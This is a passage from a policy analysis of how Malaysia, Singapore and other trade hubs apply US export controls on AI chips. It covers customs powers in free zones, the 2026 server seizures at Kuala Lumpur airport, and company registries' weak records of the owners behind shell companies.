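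The permit application is the most important link with US law. The exporter must attach a reexport licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification. The exporter must also state on the assessment form whether it has reexport authorisation, and the form's checklist includes the US licence "if applicable". This is a special rule of the kind described above, but within a catch-all. Malaysia can check whether the United States has allowed a given chip to go to China instead of deciding for itself. Its practice can therefore follow changes in US licensing policy without an amendment.

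Malaysia's penalties allow longer prison terms than Singapore's but smaller fines. A person who knowingly breaks section 12(1) faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. Without knowledge or intent, the maximums are halved. RM20 million is about US$5 million, roughly two-fifths of the value of the single US$12.2 million shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026. A large diverter may accept a fixed maximum like this as a cost of business unless the state also seizes the servers.

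The directive applies in free zones, where goods are treated for duty purposes as if they had not been imported. MITI's guideline lists shell companies as buyers among its warning signs, along with large orders from new or unknown companies and orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need. These signs are sensible, but the exporter is responsible for checking for them, and in a diversion the exporter may itself be a shell company.

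#### A weapons rule or an American rule?

Malaysia has given different reasons for the measure to different audiences. According to Rahmat Lim, MITI said in July 2025 that the directive was needed to stop people from using Malaysia to circumvent controls on US-origin chips. A year later, Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the same measure. The WTO entry, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), cites the security exception in trade law and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but does not name the United States as a reason.

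Both explanations can be sincere. A weapons rationale lets Malaysia present the permit as its own policy under a UN obligation, which is easier to defend to Beijing. It also keeps the statute's weapons test, which makes a prosecution over commercial chips doubtful.

Malaysia could remove the doubt by putting the chips on its Strategic Items List. Exporters of listed goods need a permit regardless of what they suspect. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to list the chips, but the WTO notification of July 2026 still describes them as unlisted.

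Listing would leave some cases uncovered. The directive took effect on 14 July 2025, so a shipment that left before then cannot breach it. It also covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so two companies inside the country can sell servers to each other without a permit, and a data centre can rent computing time to a Chinese customer on machines that stay there.

### No permit on the way in

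Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and its data centres need not disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). This makes an exit permit much harder to enforce. Officials can detect servers exported without a permit by visiting the company and counting what remains, but only if they know how many it brought in.

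Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the country could hardly be expected to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He said Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of them.

Malaysian customs receives import declarations that name the importer. But a tariff category for servers includes many machines without restricted chips, and no import permit identifies the ones that have them. US records would have gaps too, because the US export filing covers only goods that leave the United States. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia does not appear in it. Nvidia and the server makers know more of the customers than either government does, though even they may know only the first buyer. The US licences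 required since November 2026 should produce better records for new shipments, but not for the servers already in Malaysia.

Malaysia could also collect the names itself by licensing imports or making data centres register their chips. This would burden a large lawful industry, but it would not require help from the US government and seems a more reliable basis for enforcement than a foreign list.

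In the meantime, Malaysia's government has given US controls some effect through instructions to companies. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari said on 18 November 2026 that data-centre operators should comply with the new American restrictions. By 1 December, The News International reported, Malaysia had ordered operators across 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliates, which BIS had just put on its Entity List. The list now has practical force for those operators, although no reported statute makes breaching the list itself a crime in Malaysia. An operator that depends on the government for approvals may well comply anyway, but a shell company with no data centre has less reason to.

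Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that local authorities would examine whether chips had left Malaysia and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The date of each shipment will matter because the permit requirement can apply only to shipments made after July 2025.

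### The six laws compared

The evidence on current lists, tests and penalties in Hong Kong, Taiwan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates is too limited to show when a US chip control has force under the law of any of the four, so the table gives only the law that determines this in each.

| Jurisdiction | Strategic-goods law | AI chips on its own list? | Catch-all test | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
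| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | Not if only the US entry describes them | Notice, knowledge or reasonable suspicion of use in weapons of mass destruction or their missiles | First offence: 2 years; fine of S$100,000 or 3 times the goods' value, whichever is greater |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | No, as of July 2026 | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of such use, or of dealings with people engaged in it | Knowing breach of the catch-all: 10 years and RM10 million; companies RM20 million |
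| Hong Kong | Strategic commodities regulations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Thailand | 2019 act on weapons-related items | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UAE | 2021 non-proliferation decree-law | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The examples of Singapore and Malaysia suggest checking the control list and the catch-all provision in the other four hubs' laws. A list copied from the international regimes will usually miss a chip that only the United States controls. If the catch-all is limited to weapons of mass destruction, a prosecutor will have trouble with a case involving a commercial buyer. A catch-all that extended to any military use would reach further, and one that covered named Chinese companies would reach further still, because the prosecutor would need to prove only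 who the buyer was.

Taiwan has used that last method at least once. In June 2025 it added the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list of entities to which Taiwanese firms may ship controlled high-tech goods only with a permit. Authorities can enforce the listing against a shipment only if investigators can show that a listed company is behind it, which a shell consignee is meant to hide.

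Hong Kong is the least likely of the six hubs to adopt a US control aimed at China. It is a Chinese territory, and its government has said repeatedly that it carries out UN sanctions but not those that other states impose on their own. A Hong Kong officer might still have grounds to act if a server were on Hong Kong's own control list.

### The argument over unilateral controls

The hubs give four reasons for not enforcing Washington's controls. Their officers can apply only domestic law, they say, and states should enforce controls they have agreed on together rather than those of one government. They also argue that a neutral country should not police one great power's measures against another, and that trade with China is too valuable to put at risk. They conclude that they should punish fraud and weapons trafficking in their own territory and leave the United States to enforce the rest.

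A hub's officers can enforce only domestic law, and US officials can accept this while replying that the hub's government can change that law. The US already claims control over American goods as they move from one foreign country to another, but a local officer would need authority under a local statute to open the crate. Malaysia's directive shows that a hub can write such a rule and keep the power to repeal it. Sovereignty explains why a Singaporean officer cannot act now, but it is a weak reason for Singapore's parliament never to pass such a statute.

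Singapore can defend its preference for multilateral controls by saying that it already enforces what the regimes agree. The United States answers that agreement is unavailable because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a hub that waits for Wassenaar to control AI chips is in effect giving Russia a veto. The hubs can respond that consensus protects them from rules that one government keeps changing. A hub that had copied each version of the US chip rules since January 2025 into its own statute would have had to amend it repeatedly. Malaysia avoids these amendments by asking for the US licence, but this leaves the decision to the US government.

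Singapore's circular applies the same policy to "all our trading partners". If Singapore enforced American controls against China, it would find it harder to refuse a similar request from Beijing. The US reply is that inaction is not neutral either, since a hub that lets diverted chips through helps the buyer defeat the control. Inaction does have that effect, but no available policy has neutral effects, and a small state may reasonably prefer a rule it can apply to everyone. Singapore is also not entirely neutral, because it prosecutes people who allegedly deceived American suppliers.

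The premise about trade probably matters most in Malaysia. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres made up 43.9% of all approved investment in the first half of 2026. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that prevent China or other countries from investing and producing chips there, according to The News International.

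Washington's reply on trade is that the hub also needs American chips and customers. The United States was Malaysia's largest export market in 2024, taking RM198.65 billion of goods, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Bankers told Teoh in November 2026 that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity on US policy. Malaysia depends on both the United States and China, so it has tried to satisfy Washington on shipments without agreeing to shut out Chinese investors.

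### Export-control promises in trade agreements

The United States also sought a direct promise from Malaysia in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two countries signed in October 2025. The agreement kept a 19% US tariff on Malaysian exports but exempted 1,711 products, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* (2025). Article 5.2 calls on Malaysia to align with US unilateral export controls and to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with parties on US lists, including the Entity List. On its face, this goes well beyond the July directive.

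The two governments describe it in milder terms. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from the US trade representative's office, refers to "cooperating on export controls and investment security". MITI says the article means only cooperation on sensitive goods, and that any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law. It points to the Strategic Trade Act as the existing framework and says Malaysia did not need to amend any law to sign.

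If MITI is right that Malaysian law governs, Article 5.2 gives no new power to customs officers, who would still have to rely on the directive, with its weapons test, until parliament or the ministry changed it. If the American text means what it appears to mean, Malaysia would have to close that gap, most obviously by listing the chips.

This does not matter yet, because the agreement was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). The tariff that Malaysia thought it had secured was also in doubt. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported in late November that Malaysia had until the first quarter of 2027 to contest new tariffs that Washington had proposed. If Malaysia doubts it will get the promised tariff, it has less reason to write its own commitments into law.

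In May 2025, alongside an agreement on AI data centres, the UAE made a looser commitment to bring its national-security rules closer to US rules and to guard against diversion of American technology. The evidence that Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong or Taiwan has made a comparable promise in a trade agreement is too weak to rely on.

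## When customs may stop goods that are only passing through

A crate of servers that waits two days in an airport warehouse between flights is on the hub's territory, and customs officers can open it if a local statute lets them. The crate's customs status, the legal category that applies to goods when they arrive, partly determines what officers know about it and what they need before they can hold it.

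### Imported, in transit, transshipped, or in a free zone

Goods count as imported once somebody has cleared them through customs for use or sale in the country. Goods in transit are passing through to another country, and transshipment is transit with a change of vessel or aircraft. A free zone is a place, so goods in one can also fall into the other categories. Servers can wait there for a connecting flight, or a company can store them there for a year and then sell them.

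Each hub has its own exceptions, but the usual pattern is this:

| Status | Declaration | Inspection | What lets officers seize the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Full declaration of the importer, goods and value | At clearance, with audits afterwards | Unpaid duty, a false declaration or a missing import licence |
| In transit, staying aboard | The carrier's manifest, a list of the cargo | Rare | A false manifest or a missing transit permit |
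| Transshipped | Manifest and waybill, sometimes a permit | Possible during the transfer | The same as for transit |
| In a free zone | Often shorter than an import declaration | Possible at any time, but less routine | A false declaration, a missing permit or an unauthorised removal |

Customs agencies have less reason to look at transit cargo because they collect no import duty on it, and because delays can drive shipping business to another port.

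The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the country's strategic-goods law, defines transit, transhipment and export. To "bring in transit" is to bring items into Malaysia in order to take them out again on the same or another conveyance, whether or not anyone unloads them. This excludes a foreign ship or aircraft that is only passing through Malaysia under international law. To "tranship" is to unload items and reload them for departure under a through bill of lading, an air waybill or a manifest that covers the onward journey. Export means taking any item out of Malaysia.

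A shell consignee usually splits the journey between two waybills. The first ends at the shell, which then sends the servers on under the second. On paper, the servers are delivered in Malaysia and then exported, rather than simply passing through. This may help customs, which then has a local company to question and a second declaration to check. The distinction does not affect Malaysia's chip permit, which covers exports, transshipment and transit. It would matter more in a hub that asks for less information about cargo on a single through waybill.

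### What treaties allow and require

All six hubs belong to the World Trade Organization, whose General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits what they may do to transit traffic. Article V covers goods that cross a country on a journey that begins and ends outside it, even if they are transshipped or warehoused on the way. Members must let these goods through by the most convenient routes, without distinguishing by origin, destination or ownership. The article applies to goods travelling by air, but not to the operation of the aircraft.

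A hub that held chips only because they were going to China would be distinguishing by destination. But Article V's protection against unnecessary delay does not cover shipments that violate customs law. A hub can therefore stop misdeclared servers with little legal risk, though stopping an accurately declared shipment is harder to justify.

The hub would probably need GATT's security exception, Article XXI, to do that. It lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or is taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. It also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

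A WTO panel applied this exception to transit in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel accepted Russia's defence but held that a panel can review whether an emergency exists, so a hub cannot justify stopping goods just by invoking security. Chips bound for a Chinese military laboratory would fit the exception fairly well, but chips for an ordinary Chinese internet company would fit only if the hub could point to an emergency.

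UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to control the export, transit, transshipment and reexport of items related to weapons of mass destruction. It defines related materials and equipment as those that could be used for such weapons and that international arrangements or national control lists cover. Every hub therefore needs a transit law and officers to enforce it, but the resolution does not require a hub to control commercial AI chips that only the United States lists. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act, in force since April 2011, because of a UN obligation of this kind. The act made Malaysia the second country in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations with an export-control law, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*.

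The Revised Kyoto Convention, the main treaty on customs procedures, defines a free zone as part of a state's territory where goods generally count as outside the customs territory for import duties and taxes. Its chapter on free zones gives customs the right to check goods there at any time. States can join the convention without accepting that chapter, so not every hub has to follow it.

The chapter also recommends that customs not require a separate declaration for goods entering a zone directly from abroad if the accompanying documents already contain the information customs needs. This saves honest traders work, but it leaves customs relying on the shipper's own description.

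### Free zones and the criminal law

A free zone is part of the state's territory, and the state's criminal law applies there. Fraud or forgery inside the zone is a crime, and police can investigate it as they would elsewhere. Many people believe otherwise, probably because free zones are described as "outside the customs territory", a phrase about where import duties apply.

Singapore's law uses "customs territory" in this fiscal sense. The Parliament of Singapore's *Free Trade Zones (Amendment) Bill* (2023) defines taxable goods by the tax due when they enter customs territory from a free trade zone. In Britain, *Part VIIIA Free Zones* allows any officer to enter a free zone at any time and inspect all the buildings and goods in it.

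The belief has more basis in the United Arab Emirates, where financial free zones such as the Dubai International Financial Centre have their own civil and commercial laws and their own courts. Federal criminal law still applies in these zones. It also applies in Jebel Ali, Dubai's large port and free zone, which has its own company registration rules but is not a financial free zone.

Free zones make enforcement harder because they handle large volumes of goods that owe no duty, which gives a busy officer less reason to choose any one crate. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, tells exporters to treat a shipment to a free zone with an unclear onward destination as a warning sign. A trader seeking customs approval in a Malaysian zone must declare the country of origin and keep import and export records for seven years. An investigator who knows which company to visit can still work backwards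 from those records. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) therefore overstates the problem in Malaysia when it calls the zone a laundering step that strips a shipment of its origin.

### What officers may do in a Malaysian zone

Inspection, detention, seizure and forfeiture are easy to confuse, but an officer with good grounds to inspect goods may have no grounds to keep them. Inspecting goods means examining them, and detaining them means holding them while officers decide what to do. Seizing them means taking them into custody under a legal power, often as evidence. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the state.

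The Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2019* (2019) gives senior customs officers "full and free access" to any premises in a free zone where someone carries on an activity. They may question people, demand documents, take samples and open packages, and they may use force if someone keeps them out. Refusing entry carries up to three years in prison. The law firm LHAG's *Trade Customs e Alert* (2019) called this a significant change and advised businesses in the zones to learn the limits of the power so that officers could not abuse it.

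A second amendment, the Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2020* (2020), gives senior customs officers the investigative powers of police when they enforce the free-zone law. Officers may also seal goods that are too large or numerous to move. Anyone who breaks the seal faces up to five years in prison. Each amendment lets the minister set the date it takes effect.

A trader who needs customs approval must give a full and true account of the packages, the goods, their quantity, their value and their country of origin. The list does not include the end user or the final destination, so a trader could declare all five facts truthfully while sending servers to an undisclosed buyer.

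#### Which law officers use to hold the servers

Under the free-zone law, an officer entering premises may seize goods that could be evidence of an offence under that law. Lacking a chip permit is an offence under a different statute, the Strategic Trade Act. The bill behind that act includes customs officers among its authorised officers and provides for search and seizure without a warrant. A customs officer can therefore enter a warehouse under the free-zone law and seize the servers in it under the Strategic Trade Act. Malaysia's general customs statute, the *Customs Act 1967* (Parliament of Malaysia, 1967), also provides for entering premises, searching and seizing.

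The law customs acts under can decide whether the owner gets the servers back. The Parliament of Malaysia's 2019 amendment to the free-zone law allows customs, with the public prosecutor's consent, to settle some offences for a payment of up to half the maximum fine. Customs must then release the seized goods, unless they required an import licence and the importer had none. Malaysia requires no import licence for AI chips, so customs would normally have to return the servers after such a settlement.

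The Strategic Trade Act looks more severe in this respect, because its bill has a clause on forfeiting listed and unlisted items when there is no prosecution. This could be very useful against a shell consignee whose directors are abroad, since the state might keep the goods without trying anyone. Losing the servers can also be a heavier penalty than the fine.

Another provision in the same bill would suit chips well. It would let the trade minister name a "prohibited end-user", and nobody could then export, tranship or bring in transit any strategic item, listed or unlisted, to that party. Officers would need evidence of who the buyer was rather than of a weapons programme, as with Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC.

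### The 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport

In 2026, Malaysian customs announced two large seizures of AI servers in the airport's free zone. In each case, officials said the servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another.

In the first, on 5 June, officers found 72 servers, which customs valued at RM52.92 million (about US$13 million) including duties and taxes. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that customs was investigating under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all provision on which the chip permit is based, and had detained one suspect. In The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), the airport's customs director alleged that the shippers had declared the servers as computer components and listed Malaysia as a transit destination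 to get round restrictions. Officers also called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment.

On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers, worth about RM49.5 million. Customs said the shippers had declared the servers as electronic components and lacked the permit needed to send them on. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) relays Malaysian news reports that the cargo had arrived under a single air waybill and that customs had made no arrests by its 28 October briefing. A Malaysian firm was again assisting investigators, but its role in the shipment does not establish that it knew what was in the crates.

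Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three others. It put the total value of the linked seizures at more than RM100 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October shipments alone were worth RM102.4 million, so either the other cases were small or officials gave a very rough total.

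The October servers were also worth more than twice as much each, about RM1.65 million compared with RM735,000. They may have held newer chips or more of them, but officials have not named the models, so nobody outside the investigation can check whether the servers meet the technical thresholds in Malaysia's directive.

In June, customs withheld the names of the chip maker, the syndicate and the destination country. In October it again declined to give the origin or the destination, citing the investigation, Fortune reported. The servers were plausibly going to China, but officials did not say so. They also have not explained why they inspected these two shipments. Knowing whether the reason was a tip-off, a mismatch in the documents or a lucky random check would make it easier to judge how well customs can find the next one.

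No charges from either seizure are publicly known. If customs is right that the goods were falsely described, that would be good evidence that somebody wanted to avoid the permit. It would be much weaker evidence of the weapons link in section 12, so prosecutors may have to rely on the false declaration itself. MITI warns in its directive that anyone who falsely declares advanced chips may face action under other Malaysian laws as well as the Strategic Trade Act.

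Malaysia's two seizures show that officers can open transit cargo in a free zone and take servers worth tens of millions of ringgit. The Next Web said the June seizure showed that the country's controls "have teeth", but no public case has yet tested whether Malaysia can keep the servers or convict anyone. Two successful inspections also don't show how many shipments passed through unopened.

### The main zones and airports

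AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air. Those in the October seizure were worth about US$400,000 each, and a buyer with idle data-centre space has reason to want them quickly. The cargo areas at Kuala Lumpur, Singapore's Changi, Hong Kong, Bangkok's Suvarnabhumi, Taiwan's Taoyuan and Dubai airports therefore deserve at least as much attention as the seaports.

Seaports are still a possible route. Port Klang, near Kuala Lumpur, is Malaysia's busiest port and has a free zone for both trade and manufacturing. MITI's guideline applies the chip directive in both kinds of zone, so servers leaving through the port need the same clearance as those leaving through the airport. No chip seizure at Port Klang has been widely reported, but this is weak evidence that no diverted chips pass through it, since officers may have searched more closely at the airport.

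Jebel Ali combines a container port with a free zone where thousands of companies operate, and Dubai's airports are close enough for goods to arrive by sea and leave by air. Each change of transport can bring a new carrier and new documents, so a customs officer at the airport would need the port's records to see the whole journey. No good public evidence shows how often Dubai's officers compare port and airport records for AI servers.

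Hong Kong has little need for separate free zones because it charges no duty on most goods, but its customs officers do stop outbound computer equipment. Lo's *Hong Kong customs seizes HK$50 million of smuggled Malaysia-bound computer goods* describes two containers whose shippers had declared metal materials and cables. Officers selected the containers for inspection before loading and found computer and electronic products, in the tenth such case in five months. The goods were going to Malaysia, away from mainland China, and Lo does not identify any AI chips among them. The case shows that Hong Kong customs can stop goods over a false description without enforcing any American rule.

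### The six jurisdictions compared

The evidence is good on Malaysia, fair on Singapore and thin on the other four, especially on what data their customs services receive before cargo arrives.

| Jurisdiction | Does transit need a permit? | Data before arrival | May officers open free-zone cargo? | Grounds to detain or forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | For advanced AI chips, though the directive's weapons test leaves its reach unclear | A form to the trade ministry 30 days before the movement, if the shipper complies | Yes, by force if necessary | Suspected breach of the strategic-trade, free-zone or customs law |
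| Singapore | For listed goods, and unlisted goods with a known or suspected weapons link, subject to exemptions | Unconfirmed for transit cargo | Zone status does not exclude criminal law; exact customs power unconfirmed | Breach of the strategic-goods law, or evidence of a false declaration |
| Hong Kong | For some strategic goods; unconfirmed for AI chips | Unconfirmed for air cargo | No separate zones needed; officers open outbound containers | Misdeclared cargo, or a missing licence |
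| Taiwan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Thailand | Unconfirmed for AI chips | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UAE | Unconfirmed for AI chips | Unconfirmed | Criminal law applies in the zones; exact customs power unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Malaysia's form collects by far the most useful data, because shippers must give the chip model, quantity, end user, intended use, carrier and final destination. But the form goes to the trade ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, so customs officers at the airport can use the data only if the secretariat shares it. If it does, they could treat a consignment of servers with no matching form as suspicious. This check would miss servers shipped under a false description, so officers would also need a way to detect false descriptions.

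Because the notice period is 30 days and a transit stop lasts only a day or two, an honest shipper must apply well before the servers leave the country of origin. A rushed shipment of advanced chips through Malaysia is therefore almost certain to lack clearance, unless the company already has approval for several shipments. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can apply for such multi-shipment approval.

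### Two test shipments

#### Through Singapore without entering the market

Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and other companies over servers they bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the servers never entered the Singapore market, but did not say whether they changed aircraft under a single waybill or went to a local consignee that sent them on. Singapore Customs would have received more documents if they had gone to a local consignee.

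In either case, an officer at the airport could have inspected the crate but would probably have had no obvious ground for keeping it unless the shipment needed a strategic-goods permit.

The police are investigating whether the servers went on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. The servers had already left Singapore when that question arose. The Singapore declarations alone could not answer it, so the police had to seek records from the countries where the servers started and ended their journeys. Singapore may have had control over the goods for only days, whereas the investigation began in February 2025 and was still open in November 2026.

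The outcome could have been different if the police had received a warning while the servers were in a warehouse, because evidence that somebody had lied about the destination would have given them a local crime to investigate, with the servers as further evidence. An American supplier that doubts a buyer's story can therefore help most by saying so before the goods leave the hub.

#### A true declaration and an undeclared departure

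In the second test, a Malaysian company imports fifty servers, describes them correctly and installs them in a data centre. Six months later, the servers leave for another country without an export declaration.

The import declaration was true and remains true after the servers leave, even if the company had always planned to send them on. Customs has its best chance of stopping the servers at export, when the exporter needs clearance under the chip directive and a proper export declaration.

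If officers miss the departure, their legal position depends heavily on where the servers had been. Under the free-zone law, an officer who finds goods missing from a zone warehouse does not have to prove where they went. If the owner or warehouse operator cannot account for the shortage, the law presumes that they knowingly and illegally moved the goods into Malaysia's main customs area, and they must prove otherwise.

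This presumption was written for tax evasion and assumes the servers stayed in the country, whereas diverted servers have probably gone abroad. It could still be useful, because an operator who wants to rebut it would have to explain what happened to the servers. If the operator said they had left the country, officials could ask for the export papers. But the operator might prefer to pay any tax due and say nothing.

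The presumption does not apply to the data centre in this example if it is outside a free zone. Officers who find empty racks there would have to prove from other records that the servers left unlawfully. Alhadjri and Zain report that Malaysia's review of AI chip shipments will cover chips "brought into or routed through the country". The officials conducting it will have to prove the same for servers that may have left months or years ago.

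## What a company registry knows and can do about a shell

An investigator who finds a company's name on a customs declaration can use the company registry to get a list of people connected to it. But companies supply nearly all of the registry's information themselves, and officials check very little of it.

### The basic file

A registry's basic file on a company normally gives its name, number, date of incorporation, registered address, directors, shareholders and share capital. Companies update most of this in an annual return. Some registries also hold accounts, but a new company will not have filed any yet, and private companies in Hong Kong do not have to file them.

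Anyone can buy a company's basic file in Singapore for a small fee, but it may be out of date. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that, on average, only 78% of companies filed their annual returns as required. (The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and evaluates how well countries meet them.) In Hong Kong, a company reports share transfers to the registry only in its annual return, according to FATF's *MER Hong Kong China 2019* (2019), so a new shareholder may be missing from the public file for months even if nobody has broken a rule.

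### Legal owners, nominees and beneficial owners

The legal owner of a share is whoever appears in the company's share register. A nominee shareholder is a legal owner who holds the share for somebody else, and a nominee director is a board member who follows somebody else's instructions. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, however many nominees and holding companies stand in between.

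Suppose a businessman abroad pays a Singapore resident to act as director of a company and asks his cousin to hold the shares. The basic file correctly names the resident and the cousin. The businessman provides the money and decides what the company buys, but he appears only if the company has declared him in a separate register of beneficial owners.

A nominee director is weak evidence that a company is a shell, because nominees are legal and common. Singapore requires a company to have a director who lives there, so a foreign investor with no staff in the country usually gets one from a corporate service provider. These firms form companies and supply them with addresses, secretaries and directors.

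A Hong Kong company must record anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares, directly or indirectly, or who actually controls it, according to the Hong Kong Companies Registry. A share held by a nominee counts as belonging to the person the nominee holds it for. These rules work only if the person filling in the register understands them. FATF found that Hong Kong's domestic company-service firms tended to think "beneficial owner" meant the legal owner, in which case they would record the nominee.

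### The registries compared

FATF's Recommendation 24 asks countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly get accurate, up-to-date information on who owns companies. Labuan FSA's *Legal Persons Risk Assessment (LPRA) 2024* (2024) explains that countries must now collect this information from more than one source and assess the risks from foreign companies with sufficient links to them. The assessment raised Malaysia's rating for money laundering through companies and similar entities from low to medium.

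The evidence is good on Singapore, fair on Malaysia, dated on Hong Kong and thin on the rest.

| Registry | Local director? | Record of beneficial owners | Who may see it | Known accuracy | Penalties and strike-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Central register since 2020 | Singapore agencies | 91% filed; under 1% audited | Up to S$25,000 per offence; strike-off after two years without returns |
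| Malaysia | Yes | Central register, compulsory since April 2024 | Malaysian agencies, public procurement bodies, banks and other "reporting institutions" | 55% of active companies had filed by July 2024 | Up to RM20,000; strike-off after three years without returns, or for other breaches |
| Hong Kong | No, but a local representative | Each company keeps its own, since 2018 | Nine Hong Kong agencies | About a fifth of companies inspected in 2018 had none | Up to US$3,200 and US$90 a day; strike-off if inactive |
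| Taiwan | Unconfirmed | Report of larger shareholders | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Thailand | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UAE mainland | Unconfirmed | Filed with the emirate's registrar | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UAE free zones | Unconfirmed | Filed with the zone's registrar | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

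#### Singapore

Police can directly and immediately search the ownership register held by Singapore's registrar, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), but ACRA does not verify entries before accepting them, and its few audits do not target riskier lines of business. In December 2024, 4,165 companies had named only foreign corporations as their owners and no natural person, which gives police little more than the name of a company in another country.

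FATF found that, in practice, investigators ask banks and other regulated firms about ownership instead of consulting the register. This is sensible because a bank must itself identify the customer and can see where the money came from. But it works only if investigators know which bank to ask.

Pillai (2026), in *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai*, told Singapore's parliament that companies must verify their ownership information periodically and that ACRA's audits are risk-based. FATF, however, found that companies must send each controller a notice every year but need not verify anyone's identity, and that auditors take no account of what a company does. A yearly notice is a poor check on a shell, because a person who gave a false name can confirm it.

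#### Malaysia

The Companies Commission of Malaysia (SSM) made ownership filings compulsory on 1 April 2024 and can seek a fine of up to RM20,000 (about US$5,000) from a company that does not comply, according to its *Chief Executive Officer's Review of the Year*. The 55% in the table comes from AB magazine's *Improving corporate transparency* and predates the September 2024 deadline, so the current share is probably higher.

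FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates the country's rules "largely compliant" with Recommendation 24, one grade above Singapore's "partially compliant". Both countries received "moderate", the third of four grades, for how well their rules work in practice, as Hong Kong had in 2019. Malaysia has better rules on paper, but there is no good evidence that its police get better information about companies.

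#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has no central ownership register. Each company keeps its own "significant controllers register" at its registered office or elsewhere in Hong Kong, and must show it to law-enforcement officers on demand. The company must also designate someone to help those officers. This can be a director, employee or shareholder who lives in Hong Kong, or a lawyer, accountant or licensed service provider. Customs is one of the nine agencies with access, so a customs officer who doubts a consignee can ask for the register without involving the police.

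This arrangement leaves the suspected company holding the evidence. Between March and September 2018, inspectors visited 1,956 companies and found that 23% had no register. In October, about 10% of 624 companies had none. The scheme was then only months old, and compliance may well have improved since. FATF's *Hong Kong, China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2023) upgraded Hong Kong for its rules on supervising non-financial businesses, which include company-service firms, but the upgrade is not evidence that the registers are accurate.

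#### Taiwan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates

Since 2018, Taiwan has required companies to report shareholders holding more than 10% of their shares. These reports identify legal owners, so they could name only a nominee. Thai law limits foreign ownership in many businesses, which gives foreign investors a reason to use Thai nominee shareholders. An investigator in Thailand should probably examine the shareholders as closely as the directors.

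The UAE has no single company registrar. Each emirate registers its mainland companies and each free zone registers its own, so an investigator must first find out which office to ask. Federal rules require companies on the mainland and in the commercial free zones to report their beneficial owners to their own registrar, while the two financial free zones have separate rules. It is unclear how often any of these registrars checks the filings.

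#### Foreign companies that barely appear

A shell can be a foreign company. In Singapore, a foreign company can hold a bank account or carry out an isolated transaction without registering with ACRA. Banks and other firms filed 9,252 suspicious-transaction reports about such companies between 2020 and 2024, compared with 30,834 about registered ones, and Singapore has no complete count of the unregistered companies. In Hong Kong, a foreign company that registers a local branch does not have to keep a controllers register. In these cases the local registry may be of little use, and police depend on the bank or the company's home country for information.

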